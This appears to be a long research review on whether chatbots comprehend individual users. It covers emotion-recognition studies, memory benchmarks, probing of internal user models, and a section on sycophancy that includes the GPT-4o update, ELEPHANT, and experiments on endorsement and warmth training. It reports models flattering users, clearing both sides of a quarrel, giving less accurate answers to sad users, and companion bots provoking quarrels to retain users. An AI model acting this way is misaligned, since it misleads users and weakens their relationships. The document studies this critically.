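A system might be able to tell what a person is feeling even if it knows little about how she will behave. Ickes's test of empathic accuracy scores guesses about a person's thoughts and feelings against her own report. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* stresses that the test requires the guesser to follow those thoughts and feelings as they change.

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students at judging the emotions of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models read transcripts, while some students read the same transcripts and others watched the original videos. The models judged the emotions at least as accurately as the students, although the students with videos could also see faces and hear voices.

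That result is weak evidence that a model knows the speaker, because the student it matched had never met her. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that both people and models struggled to identify the emotions writers had expressed in their posts. The researchers collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who said which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed. Other people and five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts.

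Averaged across the emotions, the models identified 50% of those that the authors reported, while people of the same age group, gender and race as the author identified 29%. When either the models or these people named an emotion, the author agreed only 38% of the time. A chatbot with this record would often be wrong if it told a user "you're feeling relieved". These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

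People who resembled the author did better than people who didn't. Telling the models the author's demographics helped them only slightly. For grief, sadness and curiosity, the similar people did at least as well as the models. Someone who agrees with Bailey that understanding requires feeling might see some support in this, although people the same age as a grieving person may not have grieved themselves.

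A system's measured accuracy also depends on who decides what the person felt. Developers often train emotion-recognition systems on labels from outside observers, who may all misread the person in the same way. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested systems trained on such labels against people's own reports. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the person felt and about 0 for how agitated or calm. But when people were talking about something personally significant, agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, which is encouraging for personal conversations, at least for telling good feelings from bad ones.

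Much of a good score in these studies could come from knowing how people usually feel, as with Bing Chat's emotion guesses in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

### Remembering someone for months

Several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) test whether chatbots can get to know someone as an individual over many conversations, as a friend does. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced one called PersonaMem, which contains conversations between a chatbot and 20 invented users, whose preferences change as things happen to them. The longest histories run to about a million tokens over 60 sessions, according to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). The model being tested has to choose the reply that suits the user as she is now.

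For example, a user might say in March that she loves big parties, and in September that this year she would rather have dinner with two friends. If she then asks for help planning her birthday, a good reply would suggest restaurants. A reply that proposed a guest list of forty would show that the model remembered what she said in March but didn't account for the change.

Later benchmarks make it harder for a model to succeed by knowing only what type of person the user is. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), more than 1,000 invented users reveal their preferences indirectly while asking for help with something else. Some of these preferences go against stereotype, so a model that guesses from age and gender will get them wrong. *PGMem* (2026) uses another benchmark, ImplexConv, in which a new situation conflicts with something the model has learned about the user. For example, a keen runner might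 mention in passing that he has broken his ankle, and the model has to take this into account when he asks for weekend plans.

These tests only partly measure whether a system revises the right things. After the ankle injury, the runner still likes being outdoors, so a model that now suggests only films has revised too much.

A model can also choose the right reply without knowing the reason behind a preference. Suppose the woman wants a small dinner because she is tired of organising everything for her family. If her brother offered to organise a big party, she might be delighted. A model that had stored only "prefers small dinners" would advise her to turn him down. To test whether a model understands her reason, a benchmark would have to include both the brother's offer and how she would respond to it.

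Nobody can find out how an invented user would respond, because there is nothing to discover about her beyond what her designers wrote. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from real long-running conversations, objects that "a simulated user wants what it was told to want." Real people often don't know what they want, or say one thing and want another. When tested on these conversations, a model did better than chance at ranking which questions called for memory, but it could not decide when to look something up.

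*RealCompanion* also describes a 2026 study by Ni and colleagues that comes closer to testing comprehension. They had models read a dialogue, infer the speakers' beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and then forecast how the dialogue would continue from those inferences alone. The models could identify the mental states but couldn't use them to predict what came next. On Hills's account of understanding, this failure is significant because someone who can say that the woman feels unappreciated, but has no idea what she will say when her sister finally rings, has done little more than label her feeling correctly.

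A similar gap can open between inferring what a user thinks and doing something useful about it. *BASIS* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk, on requests based on a user's mistaken beliefs. It also examined SWE-Chat, a collection of real exchanges, and found that in 47% of them the user asked for something different from what they needed to reach their goal. In 89.4% of those cases, there was direct or strong evidence about the user's state of mind. If the woman asks for help writing a message to end things with her sister, having said three times that she wishes her sister would notice how she feels, an assistant that only polishes the message has missed evidence that sending it may not get her what she wants.

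### What is inside the model

All the evidence discussed so far comes from what systems write. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its internal activity. As a model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to classify the user, for example as a child or an adult. Researchers train the probe on conversations where they already know the user's category, then test it on others.

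In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used artificial conversations to train probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat-13B. The best probes identified a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. The researchers took this as evidence that Llama builds an internal model of its user.

A re-analysis published this autumn weakens that evidence. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict the same attributes from the wording of the conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. For age, the wording alone scored 0.98, the same as the probe. For gender it scored 0.92 against the probe's 0.94, and for education it did slightly better than the probe. Since the model's internal activity reflects the words it has received, a probe may just be detecting those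 words. *How High Is 0.6?* notes that this doesn't show that the model has no picture of the user. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal these attributes.

Real conversations reveal much less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) had Kimi, Moonshot AI's large language model, guess people's demographics from 7,481 real conversations. Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group for gender and English proficiency, but slightly worse for age and marital status. It did much worse for education, scoring 33 out of 100, while always guessing the largest group scored 60. Probes on Gemma and Llama models beat such guesses in some later layers, with one exception, so models may contain some demographic information even in ordinary conversations.

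Even perfect probes would show only that the model had identified the type of person it was talking to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studies how stereotyped cues, such as a liking for beer or for trips to the mall, affect what Llama, Gemma and OLMo models infer about a user's gender or age. Such inferences can be right and still reveal very little about the individual. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 received people's true demographics and matched about two more survey answers out of 150 than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

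### Why altering the representation matters

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The woman's age might be recoverable from the model's internal activity, just as it is from her spelling, but make no difference to the reply. To find out whether it matters, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the reply changes. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to steer the model's replies in this way.

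*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how such a test works, with 13 user attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. To change the model's apparent view of a user's age from young to old, the researchers average the internal representations for old users, do the same for young users, and subtract:

change = average for old users − average for young users

They add this change to the representation while the model processes a young user's message, and try several multiples of it to find the one that works best. They also need to test a random change for comparison, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter what the network writes. Only an effect beyond that of the random change suggests that the model was using the information.

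Even when a push changes a model's answers, it may not have changed the model's view of the user. A model that starts recommending comfortable shoes after a push towards "old" may just have become more inclined to write about old age. To check, one could ask it in the same conversation to recommend shoes for somebody else, such as the user's teenage nephew. If it recommends comfortable shoes for him too, the push hasn't changed a belief about the user in particular.

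On the accurate-model view, changing one belief about the user should also change whatever depends on it and leave the rest alone. So far, researchers have mostly made such changes to broad attributes. The 13 attributes in these three models have 44 possible values in total. Being tired of always making the effort with her sister is a much more specific fact about a user than her age group. A model might also represent this reason for a quarrel, but to find it, researchers would need conversations from many people who have the same quarrel for different reasons.

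### A result that would show comprehension of one person

A new study could combine the best features of these. Suppose people who are quarrelling with a relative talk to a chatbot over several months. Each person then privately records how she would react to 20 possible developments that she never discussed with it, such as a late phone call or an invitation for Christmas, and answers again two weeks later. The chatbot predicts her reactions three times, first from a short account of the quarrel and her demographics, then from her own conversations, and finally from the conversations of somebody else with a very similar quarrel.

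Suppose the woman repeats 16 of her 20 answers on retest, and the chatbot gets 11 right from the short account. If it gets 15 right from her own conversations and 11 from the other person's, it has learned something about her. If it gets 15 right from either set, it has learned about people who are angry with their sisters. If it gets 11 right every time, the months of conversation have not helped it predict how she would react.

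The researchers could then test whether the chatbot has grasped her reason by editing her conversations, replacing her complaints about always making the effort with equally long passages where she says that her sister has forgotten she exists. The chatbot should now predict that a late phone call would help, but its prediction about how she would handle a new manager should stay the same. With an open model, they could make the corresponding change to the internal representation and look for the same pattern.

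The final check is to wait until Christmas and see whether she does what the chatbot predicted. If the predictions held up for most participants, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot had an accurate, usable model of them as individuals. Participants would never have to see the predictions, so a chatbot could pass even if it agreed with everything they said to it.

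## Why chatbots accommodate their users, and what it does

A chatbot's reply can flatter the user, unlike a prediction she never sees, and companies train chatbots partly on how much people like their replies. This is probably one reason chatbots side with their users much more often than other people do, even when the users have behaved badly. Such training also makes it harder to tell from a pleasant conversation whether a chatbot has comprehended the user.

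### How ratings favour agreement

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his brother over an unpaid loan, and asks whether he overreacted. The chatbot could reply that anyone would have lost his temper, or it could point out that, by the man's own account, his brother had warned him the money would be late. If both replies are well written, slightly more raters may prefer the first, without any of them meaning to reward flattery.

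The second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these preferences. It cannot check what happened between the brothers. If replies that side with the user tend to win the comparisons, they will score higher whether or not he was right.

When the company then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, a slight preference can turn into a strong habit. In a common version of the method, a penalty discourages the chatbot from drifting far from its original behaviour, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, and the replies don't differ in any other way that matters. In theory, training then ends with:

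new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time, even though the raters were nearly indifferent. Many other things influence real training, and it stops well short of this end point, so the numbers only illustrate how the process can amplify a preference.

Some evidence suggests that raters do have such a preference. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined public datasets of the kind of comparisons companies use in training. In pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also slightly more likely to hedge instead of giving clear guidance. These gaps are small, and the validating replies may have been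 better in other ways, but training can amplify even a small gap.

Ratings probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Preferred replies were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem, yet chatbots accept it most of the time. They may take a message's premises for granted unless something prompts them to ask.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a case in which training on ratings went wrong. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

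OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

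Suppose, for example, that a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank reply. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply totals 14 and the frank one 13, so training favours flattery even though nobody decided to value frankness less.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was a poor check because the new signal had rewarded the same kind of reaction. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first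 statement, in which OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't give figures for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is better evidence that user approval can fail to reveal sycophancy than of what exactly caused the sycophancy.

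### Training for warmth

Making a chatbot kinder can also make it more agreeable, even without using any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had 3,667 replies from real conversations with language models rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, to write this way, and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

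The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's summary gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for instance by asking for the capital of France and saying he thought it was London. It was 11.9 points when the user said he was sad. Anger and happiness had no clear effect.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so the additional training itself was not to blame. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

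These questions were about the world, so the study doesn't directly show whether warmth makes a model worse at comprehending a person. But the warm models must have picked up something from the user's message for sadness to matter when anger didn't. Detecting a feeling is part of comprehending someone, yet here it seems to have made the replies less accurate, much as a friend who notices that you are upset may put off correcting you. The friend can correct you the next day, but someone who asked a warm model about a medicine may already have acted on the answer.

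### How often chatbots take the user's side

It is easy to spot the error when a chatbot agrees that London is the capital of France, but much harder to tell when it has agreed too readily with someone's account of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues therefore built ELEPHANT, a benchmark based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the image people want to maintain in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming her or by avoiding anything that would challenge her. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, points out that a model that protects users' autonomy in this way often fails to correct them even when they are clearly mistaken.

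The researchers tested 11 models between March and September 2025. On 3,027 general advice requests, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

Some of this accommodation is harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. A person tells her to join a group for mothers and babies, whereas the chatbot DeepSeek first assures her that what she feels is completely normal. DeepSeek's reply is wordier, but it doesn't mislead her. In another example, someone writes, "I still believe he was my soulmate," and the reply that the researchers count as not sycophantic warns that people often romanticise the idea of a soulmate. A friend who said that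 would probably have missed the point. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation suits only some situations, so the gap between chatbots and people doesn't measure how often chatbots do harm.

The benchmark's other tests are harder to explain away. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post collected, but the models protected these writers' face 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments did. One man had been pretending to his girlfriend of two years that he was broke. GPT-4o told him that he wasn't at fault and that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

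That reply sounds perceptive because it attributes a motive to him. The motive may be correct, but it is the most flattering one available, and nothing in the reply suggests that GPT-4o considered any other.

For the most revealing test, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers had won the vote and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions. A model with a consistent view of the quarrel should clear one narrator and blame the other. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs. The researchers also asked for ordinary replies, and counted how often a model validated both narrators or accepted the framing of both:

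| Model | Cleared both sides | Validated both | Accepted both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% | 60% | 76% |

The first column is the most worrying, because a good mediator might well validate the feelings of both people in a quarrel, but she wouldn't tell each privately that the other was to blame.

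One can work out from this column how little it means when a model says you weren't in the wrong. An average model in this test clears both sides in 48% of quarrels, so it must clear the person in the wrong at least 48% of the time. Even if it always clears the wronged person too, its verdict can only about double the odds that you were in the right (1 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 2.1). The verdict could multiply the odds by at most 6.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and by at most 1.5 for Llama-3-8B, which cleared both sides in 68% of pairs.

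One weakness of the test is that GPT-4o may have left things out when it rewrote the posts, as people do when they tell their own side of a story. A fair-minded reader who saw only one account at a time might sometimes clear both narrators too. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the test in a five-week course project and found less of this sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If that result holds up, models take both sides partly because they don't work through the story.

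All 11 models are at least a year old, and the table shows how much models released around the same time can differ. The researchers also collected most of the replies through companies' interfaces for programmers, which may not match what people see in an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts ELEPHANT to compare the two and finds that they differ. These figures therefore don't show how often any particular person's chatbot agrees with them today.

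### What endorsement does to a quarrel

If a chatbot tells the man with the unpaid loan that anyone would have shouted, he may be less likely to ring his brother. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 American participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written a post on r/AmITheAsshole. Readers of the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. They then wrote to the other person in the conflict and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers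 had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

| Endorsement compared with disapproval | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, named source varied | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which are the closest to ordinary use. There, endorsement lowered willingness to make amends by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was larger in an exploratory analysis of participants' letters, where 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement.

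People also preferred the chatbot that endorsed them. They rated its replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to come back to it. Many described it as objective or fair. This supports the first step in explaining how ratings favour agreement, and here the raters were the people who had asked for advice. It also helps explain why a company that watches only ratings and repeat visits might see no reason to change the chatbot.

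These results are hard to interpret mainly because every chatbot and every reply took a side. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to apologise than they would have been without advice, or whether disapproval made them more willing. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one exchange and didn't check what participants did afterwards. In the live conversations, they had only the participant's account of what had happened. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise did them no harm.

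Still, a single short exchange changed how people judged themselves. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to this effect, so making chatbots sound more like machines is unlikely to fix the problem. This is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for warmth changes the content of a model's replies, because this experiment changed only the tone. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect either. They trusted the reply less, just as people feel less understood by a reply labelled as AI, but it influenced them as much as a reply they were told a person had written.

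Replies that endorsed the participant were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. For the man with the loan, this omission may matter more than the verdict. His brother might have had a reason for being late with the money, and a reply that never raises that possibility leaves the man's view of the quarrel unchanged.

### Agreement and memory as care

People in a long relationship with a companion chatbot receive this kind of endorsement every day, often from a system that remembers them. One woman quoted in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) liked talking to her chatbot about her boyfriend because it always said that she was right and he was wrong, which felt like "someone was on my side." *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* apparently draws on the same 16 interviews with young adults as Chen and Hiniker's paper on artificial romance.

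Another user told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that backing away wasn't weakness, and that each retreat protected her from getting hurt, which was "actually a very smart thing to do." After this she trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often.

In that exchange, she criticised herself, and the chatbot contradicted her and offered a different interpretation of her behaviour. This looked like a reframing, and some people who give up easily do need to hear something like it, but it was also what would please her most. An obvious test of whether the chatbot had understood anything about her is to ask what it would have said if she had told it that she never gives up. If it would have praised her determination just as warmly, its praise depended on her wanting praise, not on what she was like. Sycophancy can therefore take the form of disagreement,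 and counting how often a chatbot contradicts its users will miss some of it.

Participants thought their companions became better at validating them over time. One said the more hers learned from her, the more endearing she found it. The woman who gave up easily was moved when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days or even longer before. She took it to mean that he had "genuinely remembered" what she told him and that he cared about her.

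When a friend remembers a small thing you said, that is some evidence that he cares, because people forget most of what they hear and tend to remember what matters to them. A chatbot that stores everything doesn't select in this way, so its recall is much weaker evidence of caring. It could still show comprehension if the chatbot chose a detail relevant to the user's current problem. But mentioning a stored detail, such as the name of a restaurant, can also make an endorsement like "You were right to leave" sound more considered and convincing without making it any better founded.

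It is less clear whether memory makes chatbots agree more. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. The participants' impressions don't show whether memory is responsible, since they may have grown fonder of their companions for other reasons. Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot the same question about a quarrel with and without its notes on the user, telling the story from each side, and seeing whether the notes make it more likely to clear the person asking of blame. They could test the effect of conversation length in the same way.

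The companions in these interviews weren't always agreeable. One accused its user of being unfaithful because she was sitting next to a male student in an imaginary lecture she was trying to follow. Another would angrily block its user during arguments, and she used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker see such quarrels as a way to keep users, though interviews with users can't show what the designers intended. The accusation of unfaithfulness was as uninformative as constant praise, since the first woman had done nothing to prompt it.

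### What an endorsement can show

When a chatbot tells the man that anyone would have shouted at his brother, he may conclude that it understood why he was angry. That conclusion is justified only if the chatbot would have been less likely to say so had the facts been different. If it would have said the same thing even if his brother had repaid the loan in full the day before, its agreement is no evidence that it understood him.

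This claim is about evidence and doesn't show that the chatbot failed to comprehend him. The chatbot might have followed the story perfectly and endorsed him anyway, like the courtier who praises the king whatever he does. Other parts of the reply may be informative even when the verdict isn't. The chatbot might add that the loan must have felt like the last of several broken promises. If he had never described it that way but now sees that this is what angered him, the chatbot has said something it would be less likely to say to just anyone. The echoing reply to the woman whose sister forgot her birthday contains nothing of that kind, so its endorsement is the only evidence of comprehension.

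Accommodating someone well can take a good deal of comprehension, so some critics of agreeable chatbots are mistaken when they treat all accommodation as a sign that nobody is listening. Suppose a mother mentions to a chatbot that her six-year-old is afraid of going to bed, and later asks how to tell him that the dog has died. A reply that suggests simple words, and warns her not to say that the vet put the dog to sleep, has adapted its vocabulary to the child. The chatbot could do this only by working out how the phrase would sound to him. The adaptation is evidence of comprehension because it would have been different for a different child.

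Agreement can also be correct. The posters whom voters on r/AmITheAsshole sided with were, as far as readers could tell, not at fault, so a chatbot that scolded them would have misjudged their situation. It matters whether the system agrees selectively, for reasons specific to each person.

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots can judge how much to accommodate a particular person. Gemini 1.5 Flash validated people asking for general advice 52 percentage points more often than human advisers did, but it validated people whom Reddit users had voted to be in the wrong only about as often as humans did. It was apparently responding to something in their stories. But when Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating or less indirect where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every reply or to hardly any. They could change how much they accommodated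 people, but they were bad at judging who needed it. In one small model, training reduced validation and indirectness more than instructions did, but it did much less to stop the model from accepting the user's framing.

A user can't easily detect this accommodation within one conversation, because the chatbot may endorse her in the same words whether or not she deserves it. To test for it, she can open a new conversation with memory switched off and tell the story as honestly as she can from the other person's side. If the chatbot then takes that side, its earlier support was little evidence that she was right.

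## Can a machine that challenges or reframes show understanding?

Two philosophers who have studied what it takes to be an understanding person both think that excusing people too easily is a failing. A chatbot that takes the woman's side can still seem more understanding than one that tells her she may be wrong about her sister, because when people ask someone to be more understanding, they usually want patience and less blame.

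### Understanding and permissive people

Grimm places being understanding between two faults. A judgmental person puts bad behaviour down to bad character. An overly permissive person always blames circumstances, even when somebody is at fault. An understanding person looks for an excuse, such as an illness or a difficult patch, but accepts that sometimes there isn't one. Both faults lead to false beliefs about people. A chatbot that tells the woman she has done nothing wrong and her sister is simply selfish may be too permissive towards the woman and too judgmental towards her sister.

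Grimm compares this virtue to a bow that steadies an archer's trembling hands. It corrects our bias towards condemning others. Chatbots mostly have the opposite bias with their users, so a more understanding chatbot would often be stricter.

Düringer (2021), in *The Moral Virtue of Being Understanding*, objects that judging people's failings accurately is neither enough to make someone understanding nor necessary for it. A student misses a deadline because she has been working long shifts. Her professor listens, judges her fairly, and says she now sees why the student missed the deadline but will fail her anyway. The professor shows no regret, and nobody would call her understanding. Peter visits his friend Gerald every other day after Gerald's wife dies. Gerald has no failing to judge, and Peter, a lifelong bachelor, mostly doesn't know what Gerald is thinking. But he senses when to talk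 and when to sit quietly, and Gerald rightly finds him very understanding.

Düringer concludes that being understanding means attending well to someone in difficulty and being willing to help, comfort or forgive. On her view, one can understand people without being understanding, and the other way round. A psychiatrist may write an accurate report about a patient without caring about him, and a helpline volunteer may be attentive and kind while struggling to grasp what is wrong. Some users who call a chatbot understanding may mean that, like the volunteer, it is attentive and kind.

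But Düringer thinks it is a failing to excuse a wrong that the person ought to think about and make amends for, or to offer very general advice because one isn't interested in the particular case. In one of her examples, a woman learns that her daughter-in-law has gambled away a large sum of her husband's money. If the woman is understanding, she sits with her daughter-in-law, asks how it happened, and finds out whether there is an addiction to treat, without pretending that the money doesn't matter.

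So on either account, one can challenge someone and still be understanding. But if general advice can show a lack of interest in a person, a general objection can too.

### What a reframing has to do

In psychology, cognitive reappraisal means changing a feeling by reinterpreting the situation that caused it, and language models can help people do this. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, gave models written principles for reappraising the situations people described in social media posts. *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) describes a study in which raters who didn't know the source judged GPT-4's reappraisals more effective and more empathetic, on average, than people's.

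In their own experiment, Li and Shih instructed GPT-4o to help people rethink what had made them angry at work. One example in the instructions was to consider that a colleague who makes you angry might have personal problems and need support. This is nearly the same as telling the woman that her sister may have forgotten her birthday because she is struggling. That reply may be right, but a model could give it to almost anyone who is angry with another person.

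A reframing is evidence of comprehension only if it fits facts specific to the person, addresses her own reasons, and lets her correct it. Suppose the woman tells the chatbot that she is tired of always being the one who makes the effort. She also mentions that her sister offered to come and stay in August, but she told her sister not to bother and drove up herself. The chatbot replies, "You're tired of always being the one who drives. But in August she offered to come to you, and you told her not to. Do you think she knows you wanted her to come?"

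This question would make no sense if the woman's sister hadn't made her offer in August. It also addresses the woman's complaint about effort, while the suggestion that her sister is struggling only gives her a reason to be patient. To see that the offer matters, the chatbot has to work out how the lack of effort justifies the woman's anger, which is close to what Dishaw thinks it would take to understand her.

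If she answers, "She offered, but she'd cancelled on me twice before," the offer means much less, and the chatbot should revise its interpretation. If she only answers, "That's ridiculous," her reply adds no information about August, and the chatbot should keep the question open.

A reframing can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, just as a good friend's reframing can be. A chatbot that offers a stock reframing may also understand more than its response shows.

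As with engineered friction, the user learns nothing about herself from the mere fact that a chatbot objects when instructed to. But the instruction doesn't determine what the chatbot will object to. Given the same instruction, one chatbot might ask whether she is overreacting and another might bring up August, and only the second objection is evidence that the chatbot has followed her story.

### Feeling understood and changing one's mind

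The newest study comparing validation with challenge suggests that replies written without any knowledge of the reader can do either well. In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) asked 389 adults, most of them students, to imagine an everyday setback, such as an unanswered message. Participants rated how strongly they believed a negative thought about it, for instance that the other person might be rejecting them, then read one of four kinds of reply and rated the thought again.

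| Reply | Perceived empathy (out of 7) | Fall in belief | Fall in bad feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 3.56 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Empathy | 5.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Questions about the evidence | 4.35 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Empathy, then questions | 5.58 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The measure of perceived empathy covered whether the reply seemed understanding, accepting and validating. The empathetic reply scored much higher on it than the questions did, but the questions weakened the belief more. A company that chose between the two by how understood people felt would choose the empathetic reply, even though it did less to change their minds.

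Neither effect can have come from comprehending the reader. The researchers drafted the replies with a chatbot, then edited and finalized them before anyone took part. Everyone who got the same setback and the same kind of reply read the same words, much as all of Forer's students read the same personality sketch.

A weaker belief isn't necessarily more accurate either. The participants couldn't find out why the imaginary person hadn't replied. If a real friend has been avoiding the woman for a year, the gloomy thought may be correct, and a reply that talks her out of it will mislead her.

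### Three weeks of being challenged

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations over three weeks. The 1,364 American participants either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one of three chatbots. The researchers had instructed one to support users' views, one to stay neutral, and one to question users' views and offer counterarguments.

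People felt most understood by the supportive chatbot. The feeling also grew slightly over the three weeks with both the supportive and the neutral chatbots. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so neither chatbot could get to know a person over time. Users may instead have become better at talking to the chatbots, or fonder of them.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the supportive one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

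Some of this probably comes from the tendency Ren and Schaumberg found to mistake disagreement for bad listening. But the participants may also have been partly right, because a chatbot instructed to question everybody's views hasn't first worked out whose views need questioning. People might feel more understood by one that usually agreed with them and objected when it had a specific reason.

Feeling understood by the supportive chatbot didn't seem to benefit people much in the rest of their lives. Compared with users of the neutral one, they felt no more understood by other people and were no more intellectually humble. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot making users feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. These comparisons are between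 supportive and neutral chatbots, so they don't show whether being challenged helps anyone.

### A chatbot for breakups

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) offer some evidence in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* that challenge can help. They built a chatbot called overit to change painful beliefs about a breakup, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough." In a conversation of about 20 minutes, it asks what happened, identifies such a belief, examines the evidence for and against it, and suggests other explanations. It then asks the user what now looks different.

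The developers expected that a model told to validate and challenge in the same instructions would tend to fall back on validation, so they gave it instructions for only one stage at a time. At each turn, they used a second request to the model to check what the conversation had achieved so far, including whether the model had challenged the belief.

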